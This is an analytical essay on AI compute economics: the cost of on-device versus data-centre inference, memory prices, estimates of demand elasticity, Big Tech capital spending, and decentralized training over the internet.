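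DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens a second for each server of eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and 20–22 tokens a second for each user. That is roughly 12,700 simultaneous conversations for each unit of 18 servers. By the formula above, the break-even for the H800 is about 9,500, so DeepSeek had enough users to keep the chips' arithmetic circuits busy. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, a day's service cost $87,072 and produced 168 billion output tokens. That is 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading users' questions. At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training.

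Smaller systems gain from batching too. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' trial on one B200, a batch of 64 requests raised the accuracy per joule of gpt-oss-120b almost 20-fold, a larger gain than for the dense models. This is surprising because the model uses only 4 of its 128 experts per token, so each expert would have received only about two tokens. Some of the gain probably comes from spreading fixed overheads across the batch.

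A mixture-of-experts model can also work well on a device with enough memory. If a model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and stores each in 4 bits, the chip reads only 1.5 gigabytes per token. At the new iPhone's bandwidth, the model could write up to 77 tokens a second, but its weights would need 15 gigabytes of memory. Qualcomm said in September 2026 that its next phone chips would run models of up to 30 billion parameters, according to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026). The claim is about the processor, and phone makers would still have to buy and fit enough memory.

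### What a device offers besides a lower bill

Privacy is probably the best reason to use a device. A hospital that sends patients' notes to a cloud service has to comply with privacy law and its own policies, as Chen and colleagues point out, and banks have similar problems with transaction data. The hospital could instead run one server on site for all its staff, which would keep the notes local and allow some batching.

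A device also works without a network, so it is unaffected by a cloud provider's outage or by network congestion at a football match. *BaseRT* (2026), which presents software for running models on Macs, adds that local models can respond within a tenth of a second. That speed matters for a robot that has to react to something in front of it, but much less for a 1,000-token answer, which takes a phone more than half a minute to write.

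Wang and colleagues go further, claiming that cloud computing could not sustain universal use of AI. They cite an estimate that serving a GPT-4-sized model to everyone on Earth for about 5% of the day would take 100 million H100s. But the estimate is based on only 60 trillion operations a second per H100, roughly the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers. At the chip's dense 8-bit peak, the same calculation gives about 3 million. The real number would be higher, since chips run below their peak, but 3 million H100s is well within the world's present stock.

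### The full cost under light and heavy use

A fair comparison has to include the purchase price, electricity and the time that hardware sits idle. If someone asks an 8-billion-parameter model 40 questions a day and each answer is 500 tokens long, the model writes 20,000 tokens a day. MacRumors mentions an $899 Mac mini with Apple's new M6 chip. The chip's memory bandwidth is 170 gigabytes a second, so it could write up to 42 tokens a second. This example assumes that the computer lasts four years, draws 40 watts while writing, and runs on electricity at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what US households pay.

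The data centre calculation covers two cases. In one, an office of 50 people with the same habits rents an H200 for its sole use, at an assumed $3 an hour including power and space. In the other, a cloud company runs the model for many customers and charges by the token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a price of 13.8 cents per million output tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in August 2025.

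| Who runs the model | Cost per million tokens, light use | Cost per million tokens, constant use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a Mac mini bought for other reasons (electricity only) | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Buyer of a Mac mini for AI alone | $31 | $0.21 |
| Office of 50 with its own H200 | $72 | $0.10 |
| Customer of a cloud service | $0.14 | $0.14 |

These figures are rough. The Mac and H200 are assumed to run at their theoretical limits, with the H200 storing 4,000 tokens per user. The cloud price excludes the charge for input, which was 3.5 cents per million tokens. But the differences in the light-use column are too large for these details to change the ranking.

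Idle time explains most of them. The light user's Mac mini generates text for about eight minutes a day, so nearly all of its purchase price pays for idle hours. The office's H200 would be idle for even longer, because it could produce the whole day's tokens in about two minutes. An organisation of that size would do better to use the computers on its employees' desks, or to buy tokens from a cloud company whose many customers keep the chips busy.

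For an individual, the cost is small either way. Four years of light use comes to about 29 million tokens, which would cost $4 from the cloud service or $1.30 in electricity on a computer the user already owns. Even ten times as much input as output would add only about $10 to the cloud bill. Few people would choose where to run a small model based on these costs, and privacy or convenience may matter more to them.

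Measurements support the low figure for electricity. In *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the ordinary processor of a MacBook Pro. Each prompt took 13 seconds and used at most 0.16 watt-hours, so the electricity for a thousand prompts would cost about 3 cents. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, used less power but took 88 seconds per prompt, so it needed about twice the energy.

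A company that offers AI free with another product would pay about $100 million a year, at the cloud price, to serve 100 million light users. If the same model ran on the customers' phones, the customers would pay for the hardware and electricity, and the company would pay almost nothing per answer. The company can therefore save money by moving work to devices, even when that uses more energy overall.

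A device also compares better with the cloud on cost if it replaces a large model. Suppose a coding assistant generates tokens on the Mac mini for eight hours a day. Over four years it would produce about 1.8 billion tokens, and the Mac and its electricity would cost about $980. The same number of tokens from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would cost about $1,600 at the listed price. But the cloud service would charge only about $250 for as many tokens from the 8-billion-parameter model.

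### The memory shortage

A shortage of memory chips in 2026 has also affected local models. HBM, DDR and the low-power memory in phones are all types of DRAM, made mainly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A new factory takes years to build, so in the short run the main way these companies can make more memory for data centres is to make less for other customers. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary DDR5.

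Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets, citing demand from AI data centres. The data centre construction boom can therefore raise the price of memory, which is the part a phone or laptop most needs to run a model locally.

There are few good public figures for the effect on individual devices. An estimate repeated by the gadget site KOCPC before the iPhone 18 Pro's launch put the cost of its memory at about $145, up from $39 for the previous model. The site doesn't say who made the estimate, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates the possible size of the effect. For 12 gigabytes, that is a rise from about $3 to $12 per gigabyte. At those prices, the memory for a 4-gigabyte model would cost $48 instead of $13, and the 60 gigabytes for gpt-oss-120b would cost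 $725 instead of $195. Customers would normally pay more, because the manufacturer adds its margin.

Retail prices are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, $100 more than its predecessor with the same storage, but it also has a new camera and a more advanced chip. The maximum memory on Apple's Max chips hasn't grown. The M4 Max supported up to 128 gigabytes in 2024, and OWC's *M5 Max and M5 Ultra Chips Take Apple's New Mac Studio Models* gives the same limit for the M5 Max, although its memory bandwidth has risen to 614 gigabytes a second. Apple may have kept that limit for reasons unrelated to the shortage.

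Memory capacity also determines which features a phone can offer. Before the launch, reports differed on whether some iPhone 18 models would have 9 or 12 gigabytes, and TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* suggested that the amount might decide which AI features each model supports. The operating system and apps also need memory, so a phone with 12 gigabytes could run a 4-gigabyte model comfortably while one with 9 might not run it at all.

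Expensive memory raises costs for data centres too, but they use it more efficiently. In the H200 example with short conversations, 247 users share 141 gigabytes, or about 0.6 gigabytes each, and other people take their places when they stop. A device sets aside 4 gigabytes for one person, who uses it for a few minutes a day. HBM costs more per gigabyte than phone memory, but is unlikely to cost enough more to offset this difference in use. A general rise in memory prices therefore adds more to the cost of an answer on a device than to the cost of one from a data centre, unless the device already has memory to spare.

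Developers of local models can reduce the memory needed by storing each weight in fewer bits. Apple's 2025 phone model has about 3 billion parameters and was trained to work with 2-bit weights, which take up about 0.75 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes for 16-bit weights. At the KOCPC prices, that would save over $60 of memory per phone.

### How Apple divides the work

Apple has more reason than most companies to favour devices. It designs the chips, sells the hardware and advertises privacy, and a feature that runs on an iPhone costs Apple nothing per use. Yet it has used both devices and data centres from the start. Its 2025 system paired the 3-billion-parameter phone model with a larger mixture-of-experts model on Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs on Apple-designed servers and is meant to give the same privacy as the phone. Apple said it designed the larger model for high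 quality at "competitive cost".

In the third generation of models, from June 2026, 9to5Mac lists a new 3-billion-parameter model for devices and a more capable one with 20 billion parameters, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model would take up 5 gigabytes, so it probably needs a device with plenty of memory. Its small number of active parameters should make it fast, as explained above.

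Apple rents capacity in another company's data centres for its most demanding AI tasks. It says it worked with Google and Nvidia to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles "agentic tool use and complex reasoning", on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple does this even though it has its own chips and about as much control over its devices as any company. It says the same privacy guarantees apply there. If customers believe that, one of the main reasons to insist on a local model becomes weaker.

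The iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, shows the same division. Apple doubled the chip's AI processing power to run more advanced models on the phone. But Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, also relies on server models, and Apple limits each customer's daily use of the features that need them. The limits may vary with the complexity of the request and the load on the system, and Apple plans to charge for higher limits. Server answers evidently cost Apple enough that it rations them, even with batching, while the customer pays for the hardware and electricity used to answer on the phone.

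None of this reveals how much of the computing Apple's phones do and how much its servers do.

### What would settle the question

The most useful test would run the same model, with the same day's requests, on ordinary phones and laptops and in a working data centre. It would need to measure electricity at the wall, include cooling and networks, and divide the purchase price of all the hardware by the tokens it produces over its lifetime, including idle hours. The requests should include long conversations, because the gain from batching depends heavily on the cache. Published comparisons usually measure only the chip, often with one request at a time.

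Apple could supply the remaining data from its own records. For features that can run on a phone or a server, it knows what share of tokens its phones process, how busy its servers are and what they cost. If phones with more memory process a much larger share than otherwise similar phones, memory is limiting local AI, and cheaper memory should move more work out of data centres. If the share hardly changes, the requests sent to servers probably need a better model than any phone can run.

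## Whether efficiency has raised or lowered total demand for compute

Running AI on phones and laptops takes work away from data centres, but people also use AI more when it is cheaper. Whether total demand for compute rises or falls depends on how strongly use responds to price, and on changes in AI use that have little to do with price.

### How strongly use must respond

By the formula behind the Jevons paradox, a *k*-fold efficiency gain multiplies total compute by *k*ᵉ⁻¹, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. A tenfold gain would halve total compute if the elasticity were 0.7 and double it if the elasticity were 1.3.

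If a share *s* of the compute then moves to devices, data centre demand is multiplied by (1 − *s*) × *k*ᵉ⁻¹. With an elasticity *e* above 1, that demand grows unless *s* reaches 1 − *k*¹⁻ᵉ.

| Elasticity | Total compute after a 10-fold gain | Share that must leave | Total compute after a 100-fold gain | Share that must leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 times | none | 0.25 times | none |
| 1.0 | unchanged | none | unchanged | none |
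| 1.1 | 1.3 times | 21% | 1.6 times | 37% |
| 1.3 | 2 times | 50% | 4 times | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 68% | 10 times | 90% |

At an elasticity of 1.3, half the compute must move out of data centres after a tenfold efficiency gain before their load stops growing. This may require moving far more than half the questions.

The formula works only if prices fall in proportion to costs. If a company became ten times as efficient but cut its price only fivefold, then at an elasticity of 1.3, use would rise 8.1-fold and total compute would fall by about a fifth. If a company instead cuts prices by accepting a thinner profit margin, each answer needs as much compute as before, so total compute rises at any elasticity above zero.

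Efficiency may have both raised and lowered demand for compute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares the $60 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in June 2020 with the $0.10 that Google charged for a better model by early 2026, a 600-fold fall. It finds that the trend broke in May 2024, when DeepSeek started a price war, and attributes the faster cuts since then to competition more than technology. Profit margins can't be calculated from a break in the price trend, but the break is a reason not to treat every price cut as an efficiency gain.

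### Elasticities measured on OpenRouter

The most careful estimate of customers' sensitivity to price comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model there at different prices, which helps separate the effect of price from that of quality. Studies of this kind often understate price sensitivity because better models both cost more and attract more use.

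A simple comparison across all models and hosts gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The economists' preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in a model's popularity, is 1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells roughly 11% more tokens. The 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.5 (standard error 0.22). After a tenfold efficiency gain, total compute would halve at the bottom of that range and more than triple at the top.

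Even 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who switch hosts. If one host cuts its price and takes all its new business from another host of the same model, its sales rise sharply but total use stays the same. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. Fradkin has a post at Amazon, and two of the others work at Microsoft. Both companies sell compute, so the finding does not favour their employers' commercial interests.

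The estimate has other limits. It covers only open models, because closed ones seldom differ in price between hosts. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response does not reflect customers' decisions. Nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter was programming, and Nagle and Yue (2025) put the platform's share of the inference market at just under 1%.

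The estimate's main limitation is that it relies on price changes from one day to the next, while a company may need a year to build a product around cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues accept that the long-run response could be much larger, and think the huge growth in token use fits that.

Other work on OpenRouter points the same way. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, finds that overall demand responds weakly to price, though people used some very cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that their total token use rose. That is weak evidence for a rebound in compute, because total tokens rise at any elasticity above zero and a token from a cheap model usually takes less compute. Some models priced near zero attracted little use. Regressions in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, give an elasticity of almost exactly 1. All three studies draw on the same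 marketplace, so they aren't independent evidence. The short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1, and nobody has measured the long-run elasticity well.

### The DeepSeek shock and what buyers did next

The events of January 2025 were a rough test of what happens when AI suddenly looks cheaper. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published the technical report for V3, the model on which it built R1. According to the report, V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with American companies' total budgets.

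The gain looks smaller when measured in operations. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Investors reacted as if the saving were much bigger. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

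The main buyers of Nvidia's chips went on to spend more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which covers long-lasting buildings and equipment. The four spent about $250 billion in 2024. They spent around $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, almost twice the 2024 quarterly average, and over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

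| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the largest cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

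Anyone who sold Nvidia shares because they expected buyers to want fewer chips soon was wrong about the next 21 months. But the episode doesn't show that cheaper models caused the extra spending. These companies might have spent even more if DeepSeek had never published anything. Also, most of the excitement was about the cost of training, while Jevons's argument applies most directly to the price of getting answers from a model.

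Dollars are also a rough measure of compute. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its total, and much of the rest paid for things like warehouses. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres themselves and 65% to servers and networking. Higher memory prices also raise spending without adding compute.

### Whether demand for tokens is outgrowing the chips

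Epoch AI's estimate of a coming shortage compares supply and demand in tokens, which avoids some of the problems with measuring them in dollars. The estimate appeared in a series that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as informal and as the views of individual authors. It is still the most detailed public calculation of how many tokens the world's AI chips can produce.

In one modelled case, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs runs Kimi K2.6 for *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For the whole batch, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds and reading memory takes about 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds. The rack can do both at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. Both take about 1.3 seconds at 869 users. Beyond that point, adding users would not raise the rack's total output above about 670,000 tokens a second.

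Real racks are slower than the performance model predicts. When it was compared with 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model, the GPUs had reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. With corrections for this and an allowance for speculative decoding, the paper's estimate is 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Multiplying that by the number of racks sold gives total capacity. In the paper's projection, total capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, because companies keep buying chips and each generation is faster.

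Demand is harder to estimate. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year.

The paper also estimates demand if every programmer who uses AI daily used as much as people at two companies that use it heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens each per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Applied to about 14 million programmers, these rates give between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The top of that range is well above the 500 million a second that the Blackwell chips could supply if every request were very long.

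Current token use leaves more spare capacity than talk of a shortage suggests. Token counts include input, so assuming eight input tokens for each output token, the world total is about 560 million output tokens a second. That is 3% of the 20 billion a second that the Blackwell chips could generate with Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, or 8% of what they could generate if every request were very long. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would take between two and three and a half years to catch up.

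A shortage could arrive sooner because the same chips also train models, many customers want answers at the same hours, and, by the paper's guess, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than Kimi. The paper also mentions that Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy times.

The tenfold figure should be treated with caution, because data centres can process only as many tokens as their chips can handle. If they processed ten times as many tokens with 3.4 times the capacity, then some chips had previously been idle, companies moved chips from training to inference, or the average token came to need less compute. A fall of about two-thirds in compute per token would explain the whole difference (3.4 ÷ 10 = 0.34), and demand for compute would then have grown no faster than supply.

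More recent figures from Google show slower growth. Its models processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*), 22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (StatementDog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026) and almost 32 billion in the third (ynet, *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*). That is about a 4.6-fold rise in a year, less than half the rate in the earlier estimate but still above 3.4. These figures seem to cover only what developers buy from Google, since the total for all its products was already 72 billion a minute by May.

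### Cheaper answers, better models and longer tasks

Demand for AI computing may rise because AI costs less, because it can do more, or because each task takes more computing. Only the first is the rebound Jevons described, though the three are hard to separate.

Prices for a fixed level of quality have fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the typical model in use improved from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index that combines several tests. Customers used much of the gain to get better answers instead of lower bills. A fall in the average price per token therefore can't explain the growth in tokens that year.

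New models also seem to bring in new use. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both grew quickly on OpenRouter without an immediate drop in the use of rivals, while new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly replaced older ones. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) similarly found earlier that some releases mainly attract new users and others mainly take demand from competing models. Some users who were new to OpenRouter may previously have bought AI directly from its developers, so the market as a whole probably grew by less than these data suggest.

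Customers don't always choose the best model. In December 2025, 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the top model scored over 0.7. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reports "tons of demand" for the cheaper Gemini Flash models, according to The Decoder. These customers have moved to smaller models, as supporters of dispersal predicted, but the models still run in Google's data centres.

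Longer tasks can raise demand for compute even when the number of requests stays the same. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers produces 40 times as much output as one that replies in 500. Agents also process more input. An agent that takes 30 steps to fix a program, with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output at each step, processes 780,000 tokens. If the system can reuse stored results for 80% of the input, it still has to process 180,000 tokens. That takes roughly 120 times as much arithmetic as a simple question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

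If one request in ten changes from a simple question to an agent task that uses 120 times as much compute, average compute per request rises about 13-fold (0.9 + 0.1 × 120 = 12.9). This increase would more than cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The agent's input of 750,000 tokens would have cost $45 at GPT-3's price in 2020 and costs 75 cents at the 2025 average of $1 per million tokens, before any discount for reused input. Few companies would pay $45 for a small repair that might not work. But GPT-3 couldn't have done the job at any price, so agents needed both cheaper tokens and better models. A measure of elasticity that holds the model and the task constant leaves out this kind of growth in demand.

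The computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Suppose efficiency rose tenfold over that year, prices fell in proportion, and companies used the larger stock of chips as fully as before. If lower prices caused all the growth, the price elasticity of demand must have been about 1.4, since 10⁰·⁴ is roughly 2.5. If the elasticity was instead 0.8, the efficiency gain alone would have cut total compute to 63% of its old level, so better models, longer tasks and new users must have multiplied demand by about 4.1 to reach the same total.

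The observed growth fits both the account in which efficiency caused the boom in chips and the one in which the world would have needed even more chips without it. The short-run estimates favour the second account, but the agent example shows why efficiency could add more to demand in the long run.

### The case that companies are building too much

Companies base their spending plans on expected sales, and those expectations may be wrong. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as saying that Muse, one of its new AI products, is "very compute-intensive to run" and that the company expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. If the gain comes from needing less computing, people would have to use Muse more than ten times as much to keep the same chips busy, yet Meta is adding more chips.

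A wrong forecast of demand would take years to correct. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. If a company builds for use that triples every year, it will have nine times its present capacity after two years. If use only doubles each year, the company will need just four times its present capacity, and more than half of what it has built will sit idle. Google already has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Meta has committed to about $825 billion in future spending, mostly on data centres and other computing, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026).

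The spending has begun to strain even very profitable companies. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70% in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, partly because investors worried about its search business.

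Companies are also relying more on outside money. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Portfolio reports that Meta is selling about $35 billion of shares and similar securities, and that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have offered to buy up to $5 billion of its shares. All three sell chips, so they would be helping to pay for purchases from companies like themselves. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, whose main training partner is Amazon's cloud division. Revenue from a customer that the seller has helped fund is weaker evidence of lasting demand than revenue from a manufacturer that pays for AI out of its profits.

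Supporters of the build-out can reply that customers are already waiting. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

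This is good evidence that the chips are not idle now, but weak evidence of demand in 2028 or of what customers would pay if cloud companies had to charge enough to cover all their costs. A glut might not last, because companies with idle chips would cut prices, and use would soon catch up if the long-run elasticity is as high as supporters of growth believe. The data centres could fill even if the investors lost a great deal of money.

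### A year-long price test

A large AI provider could measure the long-run elasticity with an experiment. It would halve the price of one model for a random group of business customers, keep the model unchanged, and promise the lower price for at least a year to give them time to build products around it. Other business customers would pay the old price. If use by the discounted group more than doubled relative to use by the others, the elasticity for those customers would be above 1.

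The provider would also need to know how much AI its customers bought elsewhere, because use that moves from a rival doesn't add to total demand. Invoices from all their suppliers would show this. Chip time would be a better unit than tokens, since a customer might switch from a large model to a small one or from short requests to long ones. Records of chip time per task would help separate growth in the number of tasks from growth in their length.

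The most useful figures for judging the risk of overbuilding are how many hours a day data-centre chips are busy and how much older chips cost to rent. If H100s stay busy and their rents hold up while newer chips arrive in large numbers, demand is keeping pace with supply. If rents fall faster than newer chips improve and more machines are idle each quarter, companies have built too much for current demand. Cloud companies know both figures but seldom publish how busy their chips are.

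## Whether training still needs large clusters

Even if devices could take over much of the inference, training might still need large clusters. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links between them. Researchers have found ways for the chips to exchange far less, and some groups now train models over the public internet. Their largest runs have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known run in a data centre.

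### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training usually uses data parallelism, in which each group of chips has a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. At every step, the groups average their proposed changes to the model, called gradients. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update one another several times a second.

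For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the gradients exchanged at each step take up 140 gigabytes. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual way of averaging them moves about twice that volume, or 280 gigabytes, over each participant's link. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.2 terabits a second as the top speed between servers in a data centre. At that speed, each exchange takes 0.7 seconds. Over an internet connection of 500 megabits a second, it takes 75 minutes, so the exchanges alone would take 14 years in a run of 100,000 steps.

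Data parallelism also requires the least communication between chips of any way to split the work. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) contrasts it with tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's matrices among chips that then have to combine their results within every layer. Developers keep that traffic within one server, where links are nearly ten times as fast as those between servers.

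Training in lockstep is also fragile, because one failed chip can stop all the others. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Adding chips also increases the amount of data to move. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with current technology, a three-month run can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times the size of Grok 4's. Beyond that, moving the data starts to take longer than the arithmetic.

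### Combining results every hundred steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed in *DiLoCo* that each site train alone for many steps. All sites start with the same parameters. Each trains on its own text for, say, 100 steps and then sends the change in each parameter. The system averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to the sites for the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.500, and after 100 steps one site has moved it to 0.520 and another to 0.510. The average movement is 0.015, so simple averaging would give 0.515. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which moves the parameter somewhat further if it moved in the same direction in earlier rounds. This produces a considerably better model than simple averaging does.

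For the 70-billion-parameter model, combining gradients every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the data exchanged per 100 steps from 14,000 gigabytes to 140. This reduces the time spent on exchanges from 14 years to 52 days, and using 8 bits per number instead of 16 would halve that to 26 days.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight workers did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites a less favourable follow-up study, in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to produce an equally good model. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest DiLoCo-style runs over the internet have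 had about 20 sites at a time.

DiLoCo reduces traffic only between sites. Each site must still hold the whole model, plus several extra numbers per parameter needed for training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this requires at least a full server of data-centre GPUs with fast links between them.

### Different chips in one run

The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest at the end of each round, which wastes time if the sites have different chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed most of that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Groups of chips, called learners, train at their own speeds. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step. A central program merges the versions it receives, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. It can proceed with a single learner's version, but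 it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare.

The Google team tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters and eight learners. Four used TPU v5p chips and the other four used another type of TPU, which the paper calls v5e in one place and v6e in another. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed.

| How the central program waited | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
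|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| For one learner only | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| For one, plus a short grace period | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

With the grace period, the chips stayed busy and the model was about as good as in the fully synchronised run. This is good evidence that a company can combine different versions of its own chip, but much weaker evidence that any mixture of chips would work, because every chip was a TPU, the speeds were fairly similar and the model was very small.

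*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a way for AMD and Nvidia GPUs in one cluster to send data directly to each other, without first copying it into the servers' main memory. The mixed cluster trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia one.

If these methods work at larger scales, companies won't need a matching set of chips for each training run. A company with several generations of hardware could use more of it to train one model, so a greater variety of chips might lead to larger training runs.

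### Training over the public internet

Several small companies have organised training runs on machines contributed by different owners. The table gives the compute for four of these runs, calculated using the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, and compares it with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
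|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |

Training INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s on three continents. Jaghouar and colleagues report that each site worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent one to seven minutes exchanging data with the others. The chips spent 83% of the time computing when the sites were on different continents and 96% when all were in the United States. Epoch AI rates the model about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute to train. By that comparison, the small amount of compute explains INTELLECT-1's modest quality better than the slow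 connections between sites do.

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by compute. About 17 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. To reduce traffic, they sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model's weights, at 2 bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication, on links capped at 110 megabits a second for uploads. But even with that compression, one participant's update takes up about 2 gigabytes, which would need more than two minutes to upload at that cap. The links may have been faster than stated.

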